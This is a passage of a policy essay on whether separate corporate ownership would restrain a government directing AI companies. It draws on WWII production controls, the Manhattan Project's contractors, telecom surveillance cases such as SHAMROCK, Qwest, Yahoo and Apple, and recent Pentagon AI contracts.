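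The aluminum industry is a better test of whether separate ownership caused the delay, because one company, Alcoa, was the country's only producer of new aluminum until 1941. Critics accused Alcoa of expanding too slowly. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), it began work on new plants when a federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, offered contracts with substantial profits and little risk. Production tripled between 1941 and 1943. The government also lent Reynolds money to enter the business. This case fits the view that a dominant company can hold out for better terms, and it shows how a government can weaken that company's position by financing a competitor.

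### Executives on loan and rivals in committee

Many of the Board's senior officials came from the industries they directed. Nelson had been the chief merchandising executive at Sears, and Charles Wilson, who took charge of production, was president of General Electric. The government paid some executives a token dollar a year while their companies kept paying their salaries. These "dollar-a-year men" knew what each factory could make, knowledge the government often lacked. Koistinen thinks they were more eager to protect their companies' interests than to mobilize the economy. Gropman is more forgiving, and asks where else the government could have turned in an emergency.

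Cooperation went further in the oil industry, where Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, recruited a deputy and other officials from oil companies and set up a national industry council and district committees. Through these bodies, rival companies helped plan and carry out the government's programs under an agreement with the Justice Department, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Budget Bureau's official history of the war. Antitrust enforcement weakened in other industries too. In March 1942 the Justice Department agreed to postpone cases that would interfere with war production. That June Congress let the Board's chairman exempt joint action by companies from antitrust law by certifying that the war effort required it. This power was a forerunner of section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

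Gropman reports that the country had about 184,000 manufacturing firms when the war began, but about 100 very large ones received the vast bulk of the contracts. The Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency, later put the 100 largest companies' share of contracts at about two-thirds by value. Nelson admitted that small businesses had not received their fair share, but said the Board lacked the staff to visit every factory and had a war to win. The large companies chose their own subcontractors.

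The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that accounts of the war give big business too much credit. In reviews of the book, Jaworski (2017) finds the case for the importance of small firms and subcontractors convincing, but Duncan (2017) thinks Wilson's own evidence weakens that case, because converting a factory was expensive for mid-sized firms and large ones dominated the prime contracts. Both reviewers could be right if subcontractors did much of the work but large companies held the contracts. In that case, the government needed to deal directly with the managements of about 100 companies, which brought in thousands of other firms.

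### Why priority ratings failed

The government first tried to direct production with priority ratings. Officials gave each military contract a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10, and manufacturers had to finish the higher-rated work first. No official wanted to be responsible for a late weapon, so nearly everyone chose A-1. Prime contractors could rate the orders they placed with suppliers, and they chose A-1 too. In November 1941 officials divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added ratings above those. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe this as priorities inflation. An A-1 rating had become little more than a "hunting license," which let a manufacturer look for materials but did not guarantee them.

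A rating determines who is supplied first but does not limit how much anyone can order, so better discipline would not have solved the underlying problem. In January 1942 the armed services' plans for the year came to about $60 billion, while feasible output was estimated at about $40 billion. That summer and fall, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines shut down briefly when materials ran out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. *Full Tide of War* compares the ratings to a queue with the military at its head, and the system that eventually replaced them to rationing.

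The Board's first replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, left the Board with too many decisions. Each plant reported its contracts and stocks, and the Board decided how much material the plant could buy. By October 1942 the plan covered about 10,000 of the larger war contractors. The Board did not have enough trained staff to make so many decisions well, and the Army and some large industrialists attacked the plan as unworkable.

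### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the Army and Navy Munitions Board, announced a simpler system on November 2, 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so officials expected the rest of the economy to adjust to their distribution. The plan worked like this:

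1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programs needed.
2. The Board's Requirements Committee compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programs to fit, then divided its allotment among its main contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.
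4. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to their suppliers, who did the same until the numbers reached the mills that made the metal.

The number of claimant agencies grew from seven to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum penalties as for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act today.

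An agency's estimate started with a bill of materials, a list of the metal needed to make one finished item, including what the factory would lose as scrap. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) made the main contractor responsible for collecting the figures from its suppliers. Some goods, such as common motors and fasteners, went to so many customers that their makers applied directly to the Board, which classed these goods as B products. According to the Board's directory *Products Priorities* (1945), a wooden desk was a B product if its maker used steel nails, but not if its only metal parts were screws, which were already B products.

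For the last quarter of 1943, the Board cut the claimant agencies' requests for carbon steel by about 15%, from 19.6 million tons to 16.7 million. It expected a supply of only 15.4 million tons, but it allotted more because some allotments always went unused when programs changed or factories ran short of workers.

Suppose the War Department wants 1,000 tanks, each requiring 30 tons of carbon steel. It asks for 30,000 tons, receives 85% of that (25,500 tons), and reduces its order to 850 tanks. For each tank, the tank maker uses 21 tons, an axle maker uses 6, and a forge that supplies the axle maker uses 3. The tank and its suppliers are invented, but the 85% is close to the real figure.

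| Who holds the allotment | Tons received | Tons used | Tons passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Department | 25,500 | 0 | 25,500 |
| Tank maker | 25,500 | 17,850 | 7,650 |
| Axle maker | 7,650 | 5,100 | 2,550 |
| Forge | 2,550 | 2,550 | 0 |

Each company sends its order to a steel mill with the allotment number attached. The three companies and the mill can have different owners. The Requirements Committee does not need to know that the forge exists, because the tank maker and the axle maker pass its share along in the course of ordinary business. The government coordinates four companies by controlling one input and relying on the contracts between them.

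### Planning or money

For decades, most historians gave the plan much of the credit for American war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late to deserve that credit. The plan did not become compulsory until July 1943, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no general acceleration when the plan began. They also think the metals were no longer very scarce by then, since companies let so many allotments go unused.

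The government offered good prices for weapons and often paid for the factories too, so companies hurried to take the money. Corporate profits after taxes rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan reduced central control, because it covered fewer materials than its predecessor and left more decisions to the armed services and their contractors.

The timing is convincing evidence against the claim that the plan caused the surge in production, but it does not show that the plan was useless. In a regression that controlled for falling unemployment, the plan's estimated effect was positive in every category except aircraft, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The plan may also have reduced waste in ways that the output figures do not capture.

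The gold-rush explanation gives more reason than the traditional one to doubt that separate ownership would restrain a government. If a government needed elaborate planning to make separate companies work together, its incompetence would offer some protection. But if Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right, most of the increase came before the government had a working plan. The most doubtful premise in the argument that separation does not bind a government seemed to be that the government could coordinate the companies well. Weak coordination may matter less than it appeared to if each company has a good reason to take part.

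### Where the delays came from

The Board's worst conflicts were with the armed services, whose leaders repeatedly tried to take control of the Board or replace Nelson. In March and April 1942 Nelson let the Army and Navy keep control of their own contracts, and so gave up much of his power over what companies made. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later argued that Nelson could have avoided many difficulties by taking over all military buying. Gropman doubts that this was realistic, because the services would have fought it.

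The Board was also divided. Eberstadt controlled the supply of metals and Wilson controlled production schedules, but both needed the same divisions of the Board to do their work. Nelson settled the matter in February 1943 by dismissing Eberstadt, before the Controlled Materials Plan had taken effect. By one account, he did so hours before Roosevelt was going to offer Nelson's job to the financier Bernard Baruch.

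Other agencies caused similar trouble. Officials negotiated from August to December 1942 over how much authority Ickes should have over oil. The government office that distributed certain aluminum parts to aircraft makers appears to have overstated its needs for two quarters, keeping what one history called a "double set of books". According to *Industrial Mobilization*, the government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to complete its system for directing the economy.

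The historian Wilson describes business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners" (quoted in Duncan). Executives resented the paperwork, the inspectors in their factories and the sudden cancellation of contracts, but they seldom held out against the government successfully. In 1944 the War Production Board seized materials and property only 7 times, and other agencies did so 46 times. Some owners of rubber thread, tractors and kapok (a fiber used in life jackets) sold voluntarily after negotiations, presumably knowing that the Board could take the goods anyway. The government had taken over the railroads in 1917, and during World War II it also seized some whole plants, mostly in labor disputes.

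Several of these histories are biased because officials wrote them, and officials would have noticed a quarrel between two agencies more easily than a company quietly delaying its work. Even so, separate ownership does not appear in the histories as a major cause of delay, and a single owner of the whole steel industry would still have received conflicting orders from the Army and the Navy.

### Who built the atomic bomb

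The Manhattan Project took a much smaller share of the economy, but it is closer to what Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes for AI. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, about 1% of the output that the War Production Board directed. The main official histories are Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World, 1939/1946* and the Army's volume, published by the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985).

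Making a bomb required enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody knew which method of producing them would work. Groves therefore pursued several at once, with different contractors:

| Contractor | Main job |
|---|---|
| Stone and Webster | Designed and built the electromagnetic plant for enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Tennessee Eastman, part of Eastman Kodak | Operated the electromagnetic plant |
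| Kellex, a company that the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up for the project | Designed the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by another method |
| Union Carbide | Operated the gaseous diffusion plant |
| DuPont | Designed, built and operated the plutonium reactors and separation plants at Hanford, Washington |
| University of California | Ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and did research on electromagnetic enrichment |

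No company could have built the bomb alone. The Army combined the companies' work by deciding what each would make and where its output would go next. Because none of the companies owned the others, a structural separation law would not have prohibited this arrangement.

### What the contracts offered

Under most of the large contracts, the government reimbursed a company's approved expenses and added a fixed fee agreed in advance. On a job estimated at $100 million with a 5% fee, the company received a $5 million fee whether the job cost $90 million or $120 million. It had little reason to save money but also ran little risk. The law limited such fees to 7%, and most wartime contracts paid about 5%, according to Gropman.

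The government also owned the main production plants. Under this arrangement, known as government-owned, contractor-operated, the state pays for the land, buildings and equipment, and a company supplies the managers and engineers. The government also used it widely for weapons factories. Companies could take on huge projects without risking their own capital, and the government could replace them more easily. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, for example, General Electric took over the reactors.

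Patents could have given a contractor some control over the project after its contract ended. The government therefore generally took the rights to inventions made during the work, or kept the power to decide who would get them. DuPont gave up all such rights.

### Why DuPont agreed

Groves wanted DuPont because he thought no other company could design, build and run the plutonium plants. In the earlier calculation, a refusal from DuPont would count most because the company had no substitute. DuPont had good reasons to refuse. Scientists had not yet shown that a reactor would work, the process was dangerous, and nuclear physics was far from the company's experience in chemicals. DuPont was already busy with other war plants, and its leaders remembered the 1930s, when a Senate inquiry into arms profits had helped make "merchants of death" a popular name for companies like theirs.

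Groves told DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, that Roosevelt, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff all considered the project extremely important. DuPont agreed before the end of 1942. To address its worries, the government agreed to cover its costs and protect it against losses and claims for damages. To avoid any accusation of profiteering, DuPont limited its fee to one dollar, and it planned to leave the field after the war. The government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, before the contract's expected term ended, so auditors asked for 33 cents back. That detail comes from a passage, apparently by Groves, in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*.

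DuPont's case weakens explanations of the mobilization that rely on profit alone. The company accepted a difficult job for almost nothing because its executives believed the war required it and because the government had removed most of the financial risk. Although DuPont was reluctant, irreplaceable and separately owned, it delayed the government by only weeks.

### Secrecy, staff and priority

A government can use secrecy to defeat one protection that supporters expect from dispersal, which is that more companies means more people who could object to an abuse or expose it. In the Manhattan Project, Groves divided the work into compartments and told people only what they needed for their own jobs. Most of the operators at the electromagnetic plant adjusted dials without knowing that they were enriching uranium. Separate companies may even make such secrecy easier, since an employee of one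 has no ordinary reason to know what another is doing. An AI project could work similarly, with a cloud company knowing only that it had reserved machines for a classified customer.

Employees did win one important argument, over whether Los Alamos would be a military laboratory. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, at first planned to run it as one and make its scientists Army officers. Isidor Rabi, Robert Bacher and other physicists objected, and Los Alamos opened instead as a civilian laboratory under the University of California. The scientists had leverage because the project could not easily replace them, but they used it to change their working conditions rather than to stop the project.

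Groves also needed priority over other war work. In September 1942 he asked Nelson for authority to use the top rating, AAA, whenever the project needed it. Nelson refused at first but gave in when Groves threatened to take the matter to Roosevelt. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the project's official history, also lists special ratings for machine tools, production schedules, allotments under the Controlled Materials Plan, and directives that overrode other production. Ratings could not solve every shortage. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets in the electromagnetic plant.

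### What the government gave back

The War Production Board lifted most of its restrictions in the last months of the war, and the car companies went back to making cars. But the Army kept control of the atomic program until the end of 1946, then transferred it to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The 1946 law that created the commission kept the production of bomb material under government control, and private companies went on operating the plants under contract. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* covers the debate over the law.

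This is relevant to the fear that a merged AI project would become a tool that later governments could easily use. After the war, the government gave up control of companies that had their own factories and an ordinary market to return to, but it kept what it had paid for and considered uniquely dangerous. An AI project that borrowed capacity in commercial data centers might break up as the wartime car industry did. One with its own data centers and the most capable models would be much more like the atomic program.

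### How far the comparison with AI holds

The wartime government had four advantages that its successor in 2026 mostly lacks.

The country had declared war, and both parties, most of the public and most executives wanted to win it. There is no comparable agreement about AI, as the disputes over the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models showed. Because the Defense Production Act allows rated orders in peacetime, the lack of a declared war affects willingness to obey such orders more than the legal power to issue them.

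The government also guaranteed profits, or at least protected companies from losses. It could do this again, since cost-plus contracts still exist and section 707 would protect AI companies from claims by customers whose orders they had to leave unfilled. But AI companies have a large and growing civilian market, while the Board closed the carmakers' civilian market in 1942. In this respect AI companies are closer to the companies of 1940 and 1941, which hesitated to take government contracts until the terms were good enough.

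The government mostly lacks the fourth advantage, public financing of the plants, because private companies and lenders have paid for most of today's AI data centers. It therefore cannot replace a data center's operator as easily as it replaced DuPont at Hanford, unless it first takes the building. The Pentagon's Defense Production Act budget is too small to make much difference.

In another respect, directing AI companies would be far easier. The Controlled Materials Plan at first generated about 210,000 applications a year, and the Board needed thousands of employees to run its controls. Five American companies now own most of the world's AI computing capacity. A small committee could divide their computing time among a few agencies, which would pass allotment numbers to the labs they favored. The cloud companies would then run only jobs with a number. New chips would be harder to control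 than steel was, because most of the steel mills were in the United States, while the leading chip factories are in Taiwan.

All this limits what we can learn from the war about separation. In the earlier calculation, separate firms seldom blocked the government when each was very unlikely to refuse, and most wartime companies were probably that willing to cooperate. Even if separation works as its supporters hope, it would rarely have stopped the government in those conditions. The mobilization is good evidence that separate ownership does not obstruct a popular war effort, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a president wanted AI companies to help with something that many of their managers and employees oppose.

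The wartime archives may hold better evidence. The Maritime Commission recorded the costs and labor hours of every ship it built. Bethlehem Steel and Henry Kaiser both ran shipyards that built the same type of cargo ship, but Bethlehem made steel itself, while Kaiser's yards bought theirs from other companies at the start of the war. If yards without their own steelmaker waited longer for steel in 1942 than yards owned by one, after allowing for size, location and priority ratings, separate ownership did slow the government somewhat.

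But a shortage of steel doesn't show that companies refused to supply it. Settling the question would take a documented case from 1940 to 1945 in which a company withheld its cooperation, the government could find no substitute, and an integrated company under the same pressure gave in. DuPont and Alcoa come closest, but neither fits, because DuPont agreed within weeks and Alcoa, which held out longer, controlled its whole layer of the supply chain.

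## What telephone and telegraph companies did when the state asked

Telegraph and telephone companies are a closer test than wartime manufacturers, because the government asked them for help that was secret, legally doubtful and often unrelated to any war. It made the same request to several separate companies, so their answers are fairly easy to compare. The industry also included one very large company, AT&T, which made its own equipment and ran both local and long-distance lines until an antitrust case broke it up in 1984.

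### Three telegraph companies and Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors read international telegrams in the telegraph companies' offices. Three separately owned companies, ITT, RCA and Western Union, carried almost all of this traffic. On August 18, 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies to let it keep copying foreign governments' messages. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade the companies' employees to disclose telegrams to outsiders without lawful authority.

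The Senate Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reconstructs the talks from Army memoranda. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". Army representatives then went to Western Union, where a vice president agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. On August 21 they returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed that day, on a similar condition. RCA's president was also willing but wanted to hear from the attorney general first. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part.

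Separate ownership led to a refusal, but it lasted three days at most, and the Army overcame it by pointing to a competitor. Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated the program, recalls in the memoir *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the Army told ITT the presidents of both other companies had agreed. The Army may have been exaggerating, because it met RCA's president on the same day that it returned to ITT. ITT could hardly have checked without discussing a secret request with its rivals.

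The companies wanted Attorney General Tom Clark's personal promise to protect them. No surviving document shows that he gave it, but all three were taking part by October 9. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for the president, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next June, Forrestal's office tried to get Congress to relax section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but the Defense Department did not want a floor debate, and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurance in 1949. As far as investigators could discover, the companies never asked for another assurance, and the program ran for another 26 years.

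The companies differed in how much they handed over. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, RCA and ITT gave the government access to all their messages, about 70% of international traffic other than telephone calls. Western Union insisted that its own employees handle the messages, and at first it copied only those to one country. This gave some customers a degree of protection they would not have had if RCA had carried all the traffic.

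The difference mattered more once RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape in the 1960s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had inherited the program in 1952, could then search the tapes electronically for the names of Americans on a "watch list", which came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. The companies assumed that the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, but none of their witnesses could remember anyone asking whether that was true.

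### Who kept the secret and who revealed it

None of the three telegraph companies is known to have leaked SHAMROCK in 30 years, although people who favor dispersal expect that involving more companies will make a leak more likely. According to a 1946 Army letter, only two or three people in each company knew about it. Executives had feared in 1945 that the telegraph workers' union would expose the arrangement, so they had good reason to tell few people. Some employees who handed over telegrams in Washington thought they were giving them to the FBI.

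Company officials sometimes found out by accident that their company was giving messages to the NSA. In February 1968, according to NSA documents, a vice president of Western Union International, the independent company that had taken over Western Union's overseas business, came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room. The courier who collected the film said he did not know the basis for the arrangement. But the company kept giving the NSA messages sent to one country until 1972, when officials "discovered" this again and stopped it. They did not tell the public, and the NSA continued to receive messages from RCA and ITT.

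The Church Committee learned of SHAMROCK in May 1975 from a CIA list of possible abuses, which mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The defense secretary ended the program that month. The NSA would not brief the committee's staff until August, after The New York Times reported on the eavesdropping. Snider thinks the leak came from the committee itself. That November, Senator Frank Church read the companies' names into the public record over President Gerald Ford's objections.

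Separate ownership helped Congress more than it had helped the companies' customers. A House subcommittee went to the companies instead of asking the NSA. Under government pressure, RCA and ITT withdrew their offers to testify voluntarily and demanded subpoenas, but another carrier refused to do the same. In March 1976 Western Union International gave the subcommittee an old list of NSA targets, although President Ford had asked it to respect his claim of executive privilege. If one company had held all the records, Ford would have had to persuade only that company.

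### Breaking up AT&T and keeping one point of contact

In 1918 the government took over the telephone lines, but by 1981 the Defense Department relied on AT&T to manage them. *Learning to Live with Divestiture*, a later military study, puts AT&T's share of American telecommunications at about 80%. The Justice Department was suing to break up the company, but the Defense Department wanted it kept whole.

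In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Judge Harold Greene (1981) summarized the Defense Department's reasons. The department had argued in a study that national defense needed a regulated monopoly to plan, design and run the whole network, and that the Justice Department did not understand how that network responded to an emergency. It concluded that separating local from long-distance service would therefore cause substantial harm. After such a separation, a military line from Nebraska to Washington, which AT&T could supply alone, might need two local companies and a long-distance carrier.

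Greene gave the study limited weight. The Defense Department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, had not let any other company comment on the draft, and seemed to have nobody who could check AT&T's data. But the Department had held the same general view since at least 1956, when the settlement of an earlier antitrust case reflected similar concerns. The Department's opposition is fairly good evidence that officials who had to coordinate the network found one company easier to work with, even though AT&T supplied many of the arguments.

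The 1982 settlement between the government and AT&T, the *Modification of Final Judgment*, required AT&T to give up its local telephone companies. But section I(B) required those companies to provide "a single point of contact" for national security and emergency preparedness, through a centralized organization. It also allowed them to share the cost of central engineering and administrative services, despite their separate ownership. The local companies became part of seven regional groups, which jointly owned Bellcore, a research and engineering company that served as the point of contact.

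Other joint bodies followed. In September 1982, three weeks after Greene approved the decree, Ronald Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which brought together executives from up to 30 companies. In 1984 the government opened a National Coordinating Center, where company employees and federal officials worked together to restore service after disasters and attacks.

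The best-known breakup of an American communications company therefore included a way for the government to recombine the separated companies. They had different shareholders and could compete, but they had to act together when the government declared a need. The clause covered coordination in emergencies and did not require them to help with surveillance. It also had an obvious benefit, since people want telephones to work after an earthquake. But if Congress separated AI labs from cloud companies, the Defense Department would probably ask for a similar clause, and the resulting office would give a president a way to reach all of them at once.

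### The carriers after September 11

On October 4, 2001, George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain communications and telephone records without court orders. According to the *NSA IG Report*, a 2009 working draft by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, two large companies had already called the NSA to ask how they could help. From October 8, NSA staff met separately with these two companies and a third, and told them that participation was voluntary. All three agreed to take part, each officially unaware of the others' decisions. Together they gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. The agency did not approach local telephone companies, because their lines carried mainly domestic calls.

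The draft does not name the companies, but it describes seven approaches in all:

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Agreed in October 2001 |
| D | Gave minimal help |
| E | Chief executive agreed in February 2002, but the general counsel later decided against it |
| F | Chief executive agreed, but the company stayed out because of concerns about liability |
| G | General counsel wanted outside advice, so the NSA dropped the request |

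The doubts in these cases came mostly from lawyers, who could have raised them in an integrated company too. Separation meant that the NSA had to satisfy more lawyers, but the agency could do without the companies that refused. Even a willing company could become cautious. In 2003 Company C asked the attorney general for a written opinion and an order to comply, and received both in a letter. After The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, another provider asked for a court order, which the government obtained in May 2006.

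The FBI ran a separate, informal arrangement. Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told Congress that agents had obtained records from three telephone companies by sending letters that cited an emergency. The letters wrongly stated that the FBI had already sought grand jury subpoenas, so a company that believed them had no obvious reason to refuse.

### Qwest's refusal

In 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA customers' calling records and that a fourth carrier, Qwest, had declined. BellSouth and Verizon denied the report, and AT&T would neither confirm nor deny it. Herbert Stern, a lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, confirmed the refusal in a statement quoted by CBS News. Stern said Nacchio had learned that the government had no court approval and did not want to seek any, and had concluded that the request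 violated telecommunications privacy law.

Nacchio made a more serious claim while fighting a conviction for insider trading. Nakashima and Eggen reported in *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* that he alleged the government had withdrawn a $200 million contract because Qwest refused to join an NSA program. He said the approach came in February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. Government censors had blacked out the nature of the request. According to CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?*, the trial judge did not let Nacchio argue that the government had retaliated, so the allegation went untested at trial.

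Prosecutors' papers indicate that Qwest got some of the work that Nacchio implied it had lost. In July 2001 the NSA awarded a large project to upgrade its computers to a group called the Eagle Alliance, and Qwest was one of the group's more than a dozen "strategic vendors", according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007). The government could still have punished Qwest elsewhere.

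Qwest's refusal may also have been incomplete. KSL's *NSA was spying on Salt Lake City during Olympics* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Qwest helped the FBI and the NSA collect emails and text messages around the 2002 Winter Olympics. emptywheel's *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA* presumes that Qwest was Company E, which the NSA asked for calling records for the same event. If so, Nacchio was the chief executive who agreed in February 2002, since he did not leave until that June. The safest conclusion is that Qwest refused at least one request that other large carriers probably accepted, and that nobody has shown what consequences the refusal had.

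### The 2008 immunity law

The carriers that cooperated faced dozens of lawsuits after 2005. Qwest's refusal seemed to have been the better business decision, because it left the company with much less to fear from such suits. Congress removed most of that advantage with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008.

The Act required courts to dismiss a suit against a company if the attorney general certified, with enough supporting evidence, that certain conditions applied. For the period from September 11, 2001, to January 17, 2007, the conditions were met if the president had authorized the program and the company had received a written request describing it as authorized and lawful. The NSA had sent 147 letters asking for help, and the early ones stated that the president had authorized the program and the attorney general had agreed it was legal. A federal judge dismissed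 the suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

In 1947 Forrestal could promise the telegraph companies protection only under his own administration. The 2008 law protected companies for help they had already given, whoever was in office. A company that complies with a legally doubtful request today can reasonably hope for similar protection, but one that refuses has no comparable assurance that it will keep its government contracts. The Defense Production Act also favors compliance, because it shields companies that obey an order.

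### Yahoo and Apple in court

In November 2007, Yahoo refused to obey directives issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary surveillance law, arguing that they violated its customers' constitutional rights. The case went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. On April 25, 2008, that court ordered Yahoo to comply, and an appeals court upheld the order on August 22, according to the *Statement by the ODNI and the U.S. DOJ* (2014).

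In its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, the Department of Justice asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, with the fine doubling every week. If Yahoo had held out for the 15 weeks until the appeal ruling, the total would have passed $57 billion, more than the $44.6 billion Microsoft had offered for the entire company that February. The court refused to suspend its order, and Yahoo began supplying data while it continued its appeal, the NZ Herald reported. Yahoo's refusal had delayed its participation by about six months.

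The government then used Yahoo's defeat to persuade other technology companies to comply. With the court's permission, officials showed them documents from the case, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

Apple did better in its 2016 dispute with the FBI over a locked iPhone. iPhones run only system software that Apple has digitally signed, so only Apple could supply the unlocking software the FBI wanted. Apple published its refusal on the day of the court order and asked the court to cancel the order. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies filed briefs supporting Apple. The government dropped the case after six weeks, once the FBI had another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

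The legal basis for the demands on Yahoo and Apple was very different. Congress had recently passed a statute that covered Yahoo's case, but against Apple the government had only the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789. Apple's size and its control of both device and software probably helped it too. That supports the view that very large companies resist better, although Yahoo was also large and had good lawyers.

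### The score

| Company | Response | Cost of refusing | Effect on the government | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITT, 1945 | Refused, then agreed within three days | None known | Almost none | Army files found in 1976 |
| Western Union, 1945–72 | Agreed, but gave less than its rivals | None known | Fewer messages to read | Investigations by Congress |
| Qwest, 2001 | Refused at least one request | Lost contracts, according to Nacchio | Program continued with other carriers | Newspaper report in 2006 |
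| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Refused until a court ordered it to comply | Legal costs and the threat of huge fines | Six months' delay at one company | Declassified papers in 2014 |
| Apple, 2016 | Refused a court order | Legal costs and public criticism | FBI got in another way | Open court from the first day |

None of these refusals stopped the government from getting most of what it wanted. When ITT refused, for example, the Army asked again. The list is probably incomplete, because a company that refused quietly would have had little reason to announce it, and officials may have dropped some plans when they expected a refusal. Still, the known cases suggest that the earlier calculation overestimated how often companies would block a government, because it treated a refusal as final.

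The calculation also assumed that the government needed every layer to cooperate. But in communications surveillance, each carrier has messages that the others lack, so when one refuses, the government loses only that carrier's messages. A cloud company's refusal could likewise protect the customers whose data it stores, even if every other cloud company gave in. A lab's refusal would usually protect fewer people, because a rival's model could analyze the same data.

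Secrecy seems to have affected the companies' independence at least as much as ownership did. ITT heard about its competitors only from the Army, and other technology companies learned of Yahoo's case from the officials who had won it. Apple's dispute was public, so its rivals could judge the demand for themselves and support Apple's refusal. If the government gave secret orders to separately owned AI companies, officials could tell each one which others had agreed and not mention any that had refused.

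## Military and intelligence contracts as a way of joining firms

A government can often buy what it wants from AI companies, because they sell models and computing power. The NSA had to ask telephone companies for help because it wanted their customers' messages, which the companies did not sell. Since 2025 the Pentagon has signed agreements with companies in all three layers of the AI stack and has pressed labs to accept the same terms for military use, which one lab, Anthropic, refused to do. Whether these agreements make the companies act as one depends largely on what happens to a company that refuses.

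### How a contract links separate companies

A lab needs security clearances for its facilities and staff before it can do secret work. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

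The lab also needs approved machines, and the large cloud companies have most of them. The CIA hired Amazon to build it a private cloud in 2013, for a reported $600 million, and added four more companies in 2020. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed its main cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for up to $9 billion in total. A lab can install its model in one of these clouds or supply it through another contractor. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud for government customers, so three separately managed companies were in effect supplying one product.

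Once a lab's model is installed, the lab has little control over it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, nor alter or shut down a model it had delivered. It could restrict how the Pentagon used Claude only through the contract. A lab can refuse to supply the next model, but the government still has the current one.

Standard contract terms give rival labs a common policy. If every lab lets the Pentagon use its model for any lawful purpose, officials can move a task from one model to another without asking whether the new supplier allows it. The Pentagon also launched a shared platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 to offer AI models to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

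The government can gain far more leverage over a lab by threatening to cut it off from federal agencies and contractors than from the lab's own contract. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small fraction of what the company spends on computing. But many of its other customers also sell to the government. Anthropic feared that losing federal agencies and defense contractors as customers would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value.

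These contracts let the government use separate companies' products together, but leave most of the companies' other business alone. They don't give officials a common owner's power to decide what a lab develops next or which commercial customers a cloud company serves.

### From four awards to eight agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military work. The four labs may have received much less than the combined maximum of $800 million.

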